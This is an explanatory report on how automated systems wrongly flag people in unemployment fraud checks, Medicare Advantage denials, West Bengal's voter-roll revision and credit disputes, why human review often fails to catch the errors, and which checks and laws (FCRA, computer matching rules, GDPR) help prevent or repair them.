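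Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%. That figure comes from appeals, only 8% of which ended with a finding of fraud. People who appeal may differ from people who don't, so the rate may not hold for everyone accused.

Ordinary data errors are unlikely to explain a rate as high as 93%, because they would have to affect almost everyone the system accused. A more plausible cause is a rule error, namely that the system, like Robodebt, averaged people's earnings, which could turn correct wage records into false discrepancies. The available counts do not separate the wrong accusations by cause, so some may still have begun with a false record.

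A reviewer with a claimant's weekly payslips could have seen that the discrepancy came from the averaging. She would also have had to find out whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone, which wage totals can't show. A claimant who misunderstands a question may be overpaid without committing fraud, so some of the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made it harder for people to supply the missing facts. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state's auditor general had found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Someone who doesn't know which weeks are in dispute can't easily send the right payslips. The agency says that only trained staff have made fraud findings since August 2015.

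### Rereading insurers' denials

An American study shows more clearly what reviewers find, because its reviewers reread a random sample of files. It covers Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. Insurers in the programme often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before treating the patient.

For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, sampled denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Removing unsuitable cases left 247 refusals of treatment and 183 refusals to pay for treatment. Coding experts read every file. In 162 cases a doctor also judged whether the patient needed the treatment, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the office counted a treatment as necessary.

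The reviewers estimated that 13% of the refused treatment requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%). For refused payment requests, the estimate was 18% (12% to 27%). These are shares of denials, not of all requests, most of which the insurers approved.

| What the patient received or needed | What went wrong at the insurer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair rental | The insurer had approved it but failed to link the approval to the bill | Missed match |
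| Visit for a sinus infection | Somebody had marked the doctor as outside the insurer's network | Miscoding |
| Physical therapy | Software chose the wrong tax number, so the clinic seemed to be outside the network | Miscoding |
| Hospital bed for a 93-year-old | The insurer said that her records listed only high blood pressure, and overlooked epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and arthritis | Misread file |
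| Walker for a 76-year-old | The insurer allowed one walking aid every five years, and she already had a cane | Rule error |

In the physical therapy case, the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. A reviewer who corrected only that bill, without asking why the software had chosen the wrong number, would have left any other affected claims unpaid.

Most of the wrong refusals to pay in the sample came from human mistakes during manual review or from badly programmed software. Wrong refusals of treatment more often came from an insurer's own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before any MRI scan, or from demands for unnecessary documents. The sample was too small to estimate how common each cause was among all denials.

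Whether an insurer's extra criteria were rule errors is partly a legal question. The inspector general could not tell which criteria the government would have allowed in 2019. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare, so refusals based on extra criteria may have become less common.

The hospital bed case also shows that a person reading the file can create an error. The patient's other diagnoses were in her medical records, but the insurer denied the request as if she had only high blood pressure. In another case, a staff member overlooked an approval already on file for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. A reviewer may also see the right evidence but defer to the software.

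The study's reviewers could catch these mistakes because the file contained evidence against the decision. They worked from records the insurers supplied and did not interview the patients. If a doctor had written the wrong diagnosis and everyone had copied it, the file would have looked consistent. The 13% and 18% therefore probably leave out many data errors that began before the records reached the insurer.

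### Few wrong denials end in an appeal

Within three months, the insurers had reversed about a fifth of the wrong refusals of treatment and about a third of the wrong refusals to pay. They reversed every wrong refusal of treatment in the sample that somebody appealed. Most of the other wrong refusals stood because nobody challenged them.

Appeals were also rare in more recent data. Medicare Advantage insurers received 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

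KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The 67% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because the 2025 figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by membership.

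In the same year, insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of Medicaid, and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace.

Appeal results also depend on the treatment. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), 19 insurers denied 12% of requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from an illness or operation. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials and won 95% of the appeals. MedCity News (2026) reported from a companion study that patients won only 43% of appeals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

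### Why overturn rates don't measure the error rate

It is tempting to read the 80.7% as the share of denials that were wrong. But people choose which denials to appeal, and nobody knows how many of the others were mistakes. Let q be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and w the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal reaches the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong is

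W = qr + (1 − q)w

For 2024, q is 0.115 and r is 0.807, so W = 0.093 + 0.885w. Judging from the overturn rate alone, the error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

An insurer with a lower overturn rate may even make more mistakes. In the next example, every appeal again reaches the right result.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
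|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong denials that people appeal | 80 | 100 |
| Correct denials that people appeal | 20 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 50% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 10% | 50% |

Insurer A looks worse because its patients, perhaps with help from their doctors, appeal most of its wrong denials and few of its correct ones. At Insurer B, 400 patients don't appeal their wrong denials, so the overturn rate doesn't include them.

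Appeals don't always reach the right result either. If an insurer upholds a Medicare Advantage denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or on the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to examine appeals more closely, and KFF notes that it may explain their higher overturn rate. An insurer might also overturn a denial in a doubtful case to avoid the extra review.

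An appeal may succeed because of a document that the insurer did not have before. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer denies the request, and the doctor wins the appeal by sending it. The insurer may have followed its rule correctly both times. The first decision still involved a data error, because a fact about the patient was missing from the input. The insurer's staff could not have found that fact by reading the file more carefully, and would have had to ask the doctor.

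If the successful appeals were all justified, at least about 17% of the skilled nursing denials were wrong. The true share could be higher because some patients who didn't appeal may also have needed the care. To estimate how many, someone would have to read a random sample of their files, as the inspector general did for the 2019 denials.

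## When does human review miss the error?

The inspector general's reviewers found wrong denials because they had the patients' medical records, time to read them and doctors who could judge them. They also had no reason to agree with the insurer. Most people who review automated decisions work under worse conditions.

### Four conditions

A review fails if the reviewer sees only the suspect record. A clerk who checks Joan Pereira's open debt only against the file it came from will find the same entry, even if it is wrong. A review can also fail because the reviewer has too little time to look elsewhere, lacks the authority to overrule the software, or lacks the skill to recognize when to do so. Even a reviewer with the evidence, time and authority may not use them because she trusts the software too much.

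Each of these conditions further reduces the number of errors that review corrects. Suppose an agency has wrongly flagged 1,000 people, and 600 of their files contain a document that contradicts the flag. The reviewer has time to read half of those 600 files properly. In 80% of the 300 she reads, she believes the document rather than the software. She has the power to withdraw the flag in three-quarters of those 240 cases, so she corrects 180 of the 1,000 errors. Twice as much time would raise that to 360, but more time would not help the 400 people whose files contain nothing that contradicts the flag.

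The agency could still announce that a person had made every decision, as HMRC did about its Child Benefit suspensions.

### Deference to automated advice

Researchers measure deference by giving people deliberately wrong advice and seeing how often they follow it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors with the altered advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

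The case descriptions were accurate, so these doctors had evidence in front of them that contradicted the bad advice. The trial was small, and few working systems are wrong half the time. But a doctor who catches one planted error has a reason to distrust the next answer, so people might defer even more to a system that is rarely wrong.

Experience reduces reviewers' deference to automated suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

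People may defer just as readily to a human adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Some participants saw a prediction from an algorithm, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier than usual, but the two earlier experiments gave the same result. An agency that replaced the software's recommendation with a colleague's might therefore have the same problem.

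### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. He argues that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of a prediction, and they often override the software in the wrong cases.

Green then argues that a requirement for human oversight can do harm if it doesn't work. It gives an agency a reason to adopt a system that would be unacceptable if it acted alone, because the reviewer supposedly catches the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision instead of the managers who bought the software. Green would require an agency to show, before using a system, that the system suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The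 public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Some evidence suggests that trained reviewers improve results. In Allegheny County, a fault fed false zeros into the child-welfare model. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers were less likely to follow the model's score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account of the family, which the model did not use.

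*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, points to the same conclusion. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she knows something the software doesn't. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could cite results like Allegheny's as evidence that its oversight works. He objects to agencies appointing a reviewer without ever checking whether the oversight works.

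### The West Bengal voter roll

In late 2025 the Election Commission of India began a "Special Intensive Revision" of the voter rolls in 12 states and territories, including West Bengal, which had 76.6 million voters. People could stay on the roll without producing documents if they showed that they or a relative had been on the 2002 roll. The Commission said software would find most of these links.

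The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, found that the Commission had digitised the old paper rolls hastily, without testing the quality in each state. A senior election official told the group that he didn't know whether the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60%. Earlier in the revision, in the state of Bihar, the Commission had dropped a program that looked for duplicate voters, after many suspected duplicates turned out to be different people.

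The draft roll of 16 December 2025 listed about 3.2 million West Bengal voters with no link to 2002. The Commission then used the software to look for "logical discrepancies" among the voters who did have one. It flagged a voter if:

- the name of the parent or other relative differed between the two rolls;
- the parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older (the upper limit was 50 in press reports of a court hearing);
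- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- more than six voters claimed the same ancestor; or
- the voter's recorded gender did not fit the name.

The Wire, an Indian news site, reported in January 2026 that 8.5 million people had a mismatch in their father's name, by far the largest category. Another 2.36 million shared an ancestor with too many others, and 1.08 million had a parent who seemed too young.

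The rules wrongly flagged some correct records. A woman who gave birth at 14 is less than 15 years older than her child, and some families are large. The ancestor rule did have a purpose, because in one case 389 voters had claimed the same person as an ancestor. But the Commission told the Supreme Court that only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them. Together they account for at least 95,000 linked voters, a small part of the 2.36 million.

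### How transliteration breaks a match

The name mismatches came mostly from a different problem, transliteration. The 2002 roll was largely in Bengali, and software converted it into the Latin alphabet before comparing it with the names voters use in English today. But a Bengali name can have several accepted English spellings, and the software has to pick one. If it converts a man's surname to "Ray" but his daughter spells it "Roy", the software misses the match.

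Members of the Oraon, a tribal community, often spell a common surname "Xalxo", but the software produced "Khalkho", a phonetic version of the Bengali. Other names vary even without conversion. Mohammed often appears as Md, Sheikh as Sk and Chattopadhyay as Chatterjee, and many Bengali men leave out the middle name Kumar on some documents.

Even a low error rate would flag millions of people. Suppose the software produces the family's own spelling for 95% of first names and 95% of surnames. It would then get both names right about 90% of the time and would wrongly flag about 6.6 million of the 67.6 million voters with a link to 2002.

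Matching scores commonly allow for similar spellings, but that would solve only part of the problem. Roy becomes Ray with one changed letter, but turning Xalxo into Khalkho takes four changes or insertions. Software that tolerated four would also match Roy with Das, a different surname only three changes away. A list of known variants would work better, but someone who knows the region's names would have to compile it.

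Misread digits also caused errors. The Nobel laureate economist Amartya Sen received a notice because his mother appeared to be less than 15 years older than him. According to The Wire, the software had apparently misread the Bengali numeral for 4, which looks like an 8. Such a mistake would make a 41-year-old man appear to be 81, and possibly older than his parents.

### Four thousand notices a day

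Flagged voters received a notice to bring documents to a hearing. By law, the electoral registration officer of each constituency had to decide whether to send the notice. The Commission told the Supreme Court that no notices were generated automatically and that officers signed them after "application of mind".

Two officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, gave a different account. They told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day. An officer signing 4,000 alone in an eight-hour day would have about seven seconds for each. With three deputies, each notice would get about half a minute, which is too little time to find a family on a paper roll from 2002. A senior state election official said officers opened the Commission's application, saw how many notices it had generated for an area and gave the command to print them.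 He said that whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

Booth-level officers, who each look after one polling station and often know the local families, had the best evidence but little say in who was summoned. One estimated that half the voters summoned at his station would not have had to appear if he had been free to choose. Another delivered every notice, even for a difference of one syllable, because he was afraid of getting it wrong.

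Giving officers discretion did not always help. On 29 December the state election office admitted to "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 roll and let officers excuse voters whose names appeared on the paper copy. The officer in Nadia kept summoning all the unlinked voters. District officers had also asked for written guidance on resolving the logical discrepancies, but by early January they had received none.

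Rediff's *SC directs public display of voter discrepancies in Bengal* (2026) reports that the Commission's lawyer told the Supreme Court on 19 January that the Commission had instructed officers not to send notices over spelling differences. The Reporters' Collective asked officials at several levels and concluded that this was not happening. Its account rests mostly on anonymous interviews, but Justice Joymalya Bagchi, one of the judges in the case, later made a similar criticism. According to LiveLaw's *West Bengal SIR* (2026), he said on 9 February that the software's tools were "very restrictive" and that people were getting notices because of a missing "Kumar".

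### From election officers to judges

The Court first gave voters a better chance to answer. On 19 January it ordered the Commission to display the flagged names at local government offices, let voters bring a helper to the hearing, and accept a school examination card as proof of birth date. On 9 February it extended the deadline.

Eleven days later, the Supreme Court of India took the remaining decisions away from the election officers. Its order, *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026), described a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government, which were arguing about whether the state had supplied officers who were senior enough. The Court used its extraordinary powers under Article 142 of the constitution to have serving and retired judges decide the cases, which it expected to take them a week to ten days.

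The judges had legal training, the voters' documents and full authority, but reasonable time for only a fraction of the work. The chief justice of the Calcutta High Court calculated that 250 judicial officers would need 80 days to clear about 5 million cases, even if each handled 250 a day, according to the legal news site Verdictum. The Court enlarged the pool, and about 700 officers eventually took part. By 31 March they were clearing nearly 200,000 cases a day, according to Verdictum's *West Bengal SIR| Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals*. That is about 285 cases per officer, or two minutes per case in a ten-hour day.

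They finished in early April, having cleared about 3.3 million people and removed 2.7 million. Some of those removed may well have been ineligible, but many did not know why they were removed. Samir Kumar Guha, a 78-year-old pensioner, said in Hindustan Times' *WB SIR* that officials had struck off both him and his son, although they had submitted all their documents.

Reports of the revision give many different totals, partly because the Commission kept changing the software and partly because they count different things.

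| Date | Number of people or cases | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million | Voters on an internal list of logical discrepancies |
| 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million | The same category, according to state election sources |
| 19 January 2026 | 12.5 million | The same category, according to the Supreme Court |
| 28 February 2026 | 6.0 million | Voters still awaiting a decision when the final roll appeared |
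| Early April 2026 | 2.7 million | Voters removed by judicial officers |
| Late April 2026 | 1,607 | Removed voters restored in time for the state election |
| 14 May 2026 | 6,581 | Appeals decided by 12 of the 19 tribunals |
| 7 August 2026 | 75,443 | Appeal decisions that put or kept a voter on the roll |
| 10 September 2026 | 126,000 | Appeals decided, out of 3.83 million |

More than 6 million other names had already come off the roll by 28 February, mainly because officials had listed the voters as dead, absent or moved.

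### Appeals after the election

The Supreme Court ordered an appeal route on 10 March, and the Commission set up 19 tribunals of retired High Court judges ten days later. West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April. The Court let people vote if a tribunal cleared them at least two days before polling, but the tribunals were slow to start, according to The Indian Express' *Until mid-May, barely 6,000 appeals cleared by Bengal SIR tribunals*. About 2.7 million removed voters missed the election.

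According to the Commission's figures from September, removed voters filed 2.22 million appeals, and officials who objected to people the judges had cleared filed 1.61 million. An independent count by the Civic Research Group in Kolkata supports the Commission. It found appeals by 1.9 million removed voters even though the group could check only 87% of the records, according to The Siasat Daily's *Bengal SIR*. Both counts contradict a lawyer's statement to the Court in August that only about 700,000 of the appeals came from removed voters, and The Wire's conclusion that three-quarters of those removed had never appealed.

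Voters have won most of the decided appeals. According to an official reply quoted in Chatterjee's *West Bengal and Election Commission*, 91% of decisions by 7 August were for inclusion. That figure also counts failed attempts by officials to have someone removed, so not all of these decisions were restorations. National Herald's *Appellate tribunals can’t issue notices, hold virtual hearings or download orders* gives a later figure of 93% of about 106,000 cleared appeals. If all of those were restorations, the tribunals would have reversed 3.6% of the 2.7 million removals.

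Nobody can tell yet whether the other removals were equally doubtful. The tribunals reviewed the documents first and planned to hold hearings only for doubtful cases, so they may have decided the easiest appeals first. The decisions also came disproportionately from a few places, with more than half of those in the Civic Research Group's count coming from one district, Hooghly. The group warned against using the approval rate to predict the remaining decisions.

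The tribunals' expert judges could restore a voter, but they could not easily obtain evidence. At a meeting on 11 August, about a dozen of them recorded that the Commission's online portal did not let them notify the parties, collect further documents or hold video hearings, according to extracts from the minutes in the Indian Express' *Dozen Bengal Tribunal judges flag their EC portal*. When the judges asked for documents by email through district officials, they got few replies. A month later, the Commission told the Supreme Court that its software let the judges hold hearings from anywhere.

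The officials' 1.61 million appeals took up the same judges' time. According to Hindustan Times' *West Bengal SIR*, the Commission said in an affidavit of 26 October that officers of the state's chief electoral officer had filed the appeals under their own legal authority and had not referred them to the Commission. The Commission also pointed out that the Court had expressly allowed such appeals.

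Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* reported that officials had appealed against every voter whom the judges cleared at 7,335 polling stations. This is weak evidence that they filed appeals in bulk without reading the files, because those stations averaged fewer than four cleared voters each and officials appealed against about half of all cleared voters. Even if they had picked names at random, they would have appealed against everyone at one in eight of the stations with three cleared voters. The overall number is better evidence of haste, since few offices could examine 1.61 million judicial decisions one by one.

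On 23 November the Supreme Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters first and postpone the officials' appeals, and asked the Commission to add more tribunals. According to ETV Bharat's *SC To Consider Plea To Extend Priority For Voter Appeals* (2026), a lawyer for the voters counted about 200,000 pending appeals in seven cities that were about to hold local elections. Justice Bagchi said that many people in Kolkata had valid passports and that such cases need not take long.

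### How American credit bureaus check a dispute

In West Bengal, reviewers usually had some evidence but too little time to read it. Credit disputes in the United States often fail because nobody checks a second source.

Suppose Joan lived there and disputed the store-card debt that she had already paid. She sends the credit bureau a page of explanation and her bank statement. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. It reduces her complaint to a short code and sends it to the shop through an online system that the large bureaus share, possibly with her bank statement attached. An employee of the shop looks up the account in the stale ledger that the disputed entry came from, sees an open balance and reports that the debt is "verified". The bureau keeps the entry and tells Joan the result.

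The same procedure can catch other errors, such as a namesake's default that the bureau put in Joan's file. The lender can compare Joan's birth date and Social Security number with the account holder's and see that they are different people. But if the creditor made the false match itself, its records will agree with its report. This is why the son who received his father's medical bills could dispute them about 30 times without success.

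In the FTC's 2015 follow-up of people with unresolved disputes, half of those who still believed an entry was false planned to give up. A bureau therefore can't treat an abandoned dispute as a sign that its record was right. Among people whose disputes had succeeded, the FTC found two cases, about 1%, in which deleted negative information had returned to the file. The FTC recommended that bureaus improve how they tell people the results.

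The volume of disputes makes thorough investigation expensive. If Equifax spent ten minutes on each of its 765,000 disputes a month, it would need about 900 full-time staff. Sending the creditor a short code that it can answer in seconds costs far less.

In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, partly for failing to consider documents that people sent with their disputes. The same month it sued Experian, another of the three large credit bureaus, alleging that Experian accepted creditors' answers uncritically, even when they were implausible.

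The CFPB received more than 3 million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reporting. Credit-reporting complaints reached a record the next year, while enforcement largely stopped. The complaints are not confirmed errors, and the industry says credit-repair companies file many of them in bulk. If so, the bureaus have even less time for each genuine dispute.

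## Which checks and legal duties prevent or repair the errors?

A credit bureau can send a creditor a short code at almost no cost, while a proper investigation might take someone ten minutes. Whether the investigation is worth the time depends on how often records are wrong and how much damage the errors do.

### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that a flag is wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong flag and C the cost of checking it. A check that finds every wrong flag pays when

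pH > C

Suppose a British council gives people who live alone a discount of £40 a month on their local tax. Its software compares claims with credit files and flags a claimant, Owen Price, because another adult seems to live at his address. Having a clerk check the flag costs £10. About 22% of such flags are wrong, and wrongly losing the discount costs a claimant £200 in money and time. Acting without a check would therefore cause an expected £44 of harm per flag (0.22 × £200), so the council should spend the £10.

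| Change to the example | Expected harm the check prevents | Worth £10? |
|---|---|---|
| None | £44 | Yes |
| Only 4% of flags are wrong | £8 | No |
| Only 4% are wrong, but each does £2,000 of harm | £80 | Yes |
| The check finds only 27% of the wrong flags | £12 | Barely |

The last row is realistic, since HMRC's payroll check achieved roughly 27% in the Child Benefit pilot. A check can also clear people who are ineligible. If the clerk wrongly clears 2% of the correct flags, and each mistake costs £500 in lost tax, the average loss is 0.78 × 0.02 × £500 = £7.80 per flag, which the council should subtract from the £44.

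The hardest number to obtain is p, which the council can estimate only by thoroughly checking a random sample of flags, including ones that nobody contests.

### A date and a source on each field

Protection can start when a clerk or a program stores a fact. Each field should show when somebody last confirmed the fact and who supplied it. Software can then treat old entries differently from recent ones, which Joan Pereira's bank could not do with her store-card debt.

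The date also fits into the cost rule. If a kind of fact changes at rate a per year, an entry confirmed t years ago is false with probability 1 − e^(−at). If acting on a false entry does harm H, refreshing it first pays once

t > −ln(1 − C/H) / a

If checking an address costs £10 and using an outdated one causes £200 of harm, a check is worthwhile once the chance that the address is outdated exceeds 5%. At the American moving rate of 8.4% a year, that takes about seven months. A date of birth never changes, so the age of the record alone is no reason to check it.

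Dates mainly help against stale records. Sources help a reviewer see that two entries from the same shop are one piece of evidence, and whom to ask about them. Dates and sources cost little to store, but the programs that move data have to preserve the original dates. If an import stamps every copied address with today's date, a stale entry looks current, which is worse than having no date.

### A match threshold that reflects the harm

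Linking two records does more good than harm when the odds that they belong to the same person exceed F/M, where F is the harm of a false match and M is the harm of a missed one. Each doubling of F/M raises the right Fellegi–Sunter threshold by one point.

In the bureau with 10 million files, a pair of records needs about 23.3 points to have even odds of being a match. That is the right threshold if a false match and a missed match are equally harmful. If a false match is 100 times as harmful, the threshold should be 29.9. The default reported for a Joan Pereira at a different address scored 25.5, so the odds were 4.8 to 1 that it belonged to our Joan. The bureau should put it in her file only if a false match would do less than 4.8 times the harm of a missed one.

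One database may therefore need several thresholds, since a false match with a sex-offender register can lead to someone losing a job, while one on a mailing list only wastes postage.

A higher threshold misses more correct matches. In the earlier example, it missed 26% of the right files at 30 points, compared with 4.6% at 25. The threshold also doesn't fix stale or miscoded entries already in the right file.

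### A second source before the flag becomes an action

Owen was flagged because the credit file still lists a former flatmate at his address. She moved out in the spring and never told her bank. A clerk can confirm that she has left by looking her up on the tax roll of the town she moved to.

Checking data against the right independent source can expose any kind of error. HMRC's restored payroll check is one such safeguard.

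A second source must be independent of the first to be a reliable check. Suppose the council compares the credit file with a second database that has wrong entries for 5% of people. If those errors are unrelated to the credit file, the database will repeat a false entry about one time in 20. If it copies half its entries from the credit file, it will repeat the false entry more than half the time, and the clerk will take the agreement as confirmation.

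Besides the £10 of staff time, the council needs legal permission to search the other database. Each search also shows personal data to more people, most of whom have no reason to see it.

### A notice that names the record

If the second source doesn't settle the matter, the council has to ask Owen. Its letter has to be specific for him to be able to answer it. If it says that a credit file still listed a second adult at his address in August, rather than just that his circumstances may have changed, he can reply with the date she left.

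Specific notices work best against false matches and missing records, because people know which debts, jobs and journeys are theirs. They work poorly against errors in a person's favour, because few people report them.

A detailed notice can reveal another person's data. If the bank told Joan everything about the default in her file, it would disclose another woman's finances. The bank can usually give the creditor, date and amount and leave out the rest. A detailed notice may also help a dishonest claimant work out which document to forge. More people will reply to it, so the agency needs staff to read the replies.

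### Payment continues until the person answers

Leaving a payment or a voter registration in place while the facts are in doubt keeps an error from doing harm, though it doesn't correct the record. The cost is what the agency pays to people who turn out to be ineligible. Since 78% of the council's flags are right, leaving the discount in place for a month costs 0.78 × £40 = £31 per flag if the council recovers none of it. That is less than the £44 of expected harm.

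If the clerk has already made the £10 check and it cleared 80% of the wrong flags, only about 5% of the remaining flags are wrong. Waiting another month would then prevent about £11 of expected harm and cost £38, so on costs alone the council should stop the discount at once. There is still a good case for waiting, because people have a claim to be heard before they lose an entitlement, and the few wrongly flagged people whom the check missed may have no other way to correct the record.

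Waiting is cheaper for voter rolls, because a registration does no damage unless an ineligible person votes.

If someone doesn't answer the letter, the agency can try a phone call or a visit. If they still don't answer, it can decide on the evidence it holds instead of treating their silence as proof.

### Corrections for every copy

An organisation that corrects a record should send the correction to everyone who received the incorrect version. To do that, it must log each disclosure when it happens, before anyone knows about an error.

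In the earlier example, ten agencies each updated their copy 95% of the time, so all ten were right in only 60% of cases. If each agency had to confirm the update, and the register sent it once more to those that did not, all ten would be right in about 98% of cases, assuming the second attempt also worked 95% of the time.

Sending each correction to everyone who received the false value stops old errors of every kind from coming back. This takes a lot of work because the recipients also have to find and rerun the decisions they made with that value. A mistaken correction would spread the same way, so each recipient should also keep the old value.

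### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs American credit bureaus and background-screening firms. Its accuracy rule covers the procedures they use, so a false entry does not by itself break the law. The rule requires accuracy about "the individual about whom the report relates" (US Code, 2023), so a genuine default is inaccurate if it appears in the wrong person's file.

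If Joan disputes an entry, the US Code gives the bureau 30 days to do a free "reasonable reinvestigation" and either record the item's current status or delete it. The US Code (2017) then requires the bureau to send her the written result and a revised report within five business days. She can also ask how the bureau checked the entry.

The Act requires a second source only for damaging information from an interview with someone such as a neighbour or friend. The agency must confirm that information with a source that has "independent and direct knowledge", according to the US Code, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. A debt reported in a lender's monthly data file needs no such confirmation, although many more people are refused loans because of data files than because of interviews.

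The Act has other gaps:

- A lender can refuse Joan first and tell her about the report afterwards. An employer must give her a copy before rejecting her, but the Act doesn't fix how long it has to wait for her reply.
- After a deletion, the bureau notifies earlier recipients of the report only if Joan asks and names them.
- The accuracy rule binds the companies that sell reports. It doesn't reach the bank's own clerk who entered "casual" for a permanent teacher.

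### The US computer matching law

American benefit agencies face a stricter rule under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers programmes that compare federal records with other databases to check who is entitled to benefits. As originally worded, the Act barred agencies from stopping or reducing a payment because of a match until an officer or employee had "independently verified" the information.

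Where income is in question, verification includes confirming how much the person had, whether they could use it and when they had it. An agency that followed this rule would have had to find out in which fortnights Mia Tran, the Australian warehouse worker, earned her money before charging her with a debt, rather than relying on her annual total.

The agency must also tell the person what it found, let her contest it and wait for the response period to end. These duties nearly match the sequence of checking a second source, giving notice and continuing payment.

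But the Social Security Administration (1997) tells its staff that they need not verify a match if the agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal committee, has approved an exception. The exception covers only data on people's identity and the benefits a federal programme paid them. The amounts are probably right, since an agency presumably knows what it paid, but they could still be matched to the wrong person.

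The Privacy Act, in the text published by the US Department of Justice, exempts matches for tax administration, some programmes that intercept tax refunds, and matches that gather evidence in an open investigation of a named person. The Act also does not cover a state that compares only its own databases.

Agencies also disagree about which programmes the law covers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, the Government Accountability Office attributed this partly to unclear guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the law.

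### Accuracy and automated decisions in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to companies and most public agencies. It requires them to keep personal data "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and to be able to show that they comply. A bank customer can demand that the bank correct a false entry without undue delay. While the bank checks the entry, she can also require it to restrict how it uses the data, though this doesn't oblige the bank to lend to her.

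The GDPR has a stronger rule than American credit law for correcting data that has already been shared. An organisation that corrects an entry must tell everyone it sent the data to, without waiting for the person affected to name them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

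In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected credit agencies' argument that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. A bank had refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and erase entries that she said were false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret.

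The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the loan applicant, OQ, an explanation, and the bank generally didn't have the details to give one. The ruling leaves open how much weight a lender can give a score before Article 22 applies.

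In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the ten-euro phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company's explanation must describe the procedure it actually used and let the customer understand which of her data went into the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The general right of access, which also covers a credit profile that the company created itself, lets her check whether the data are true.

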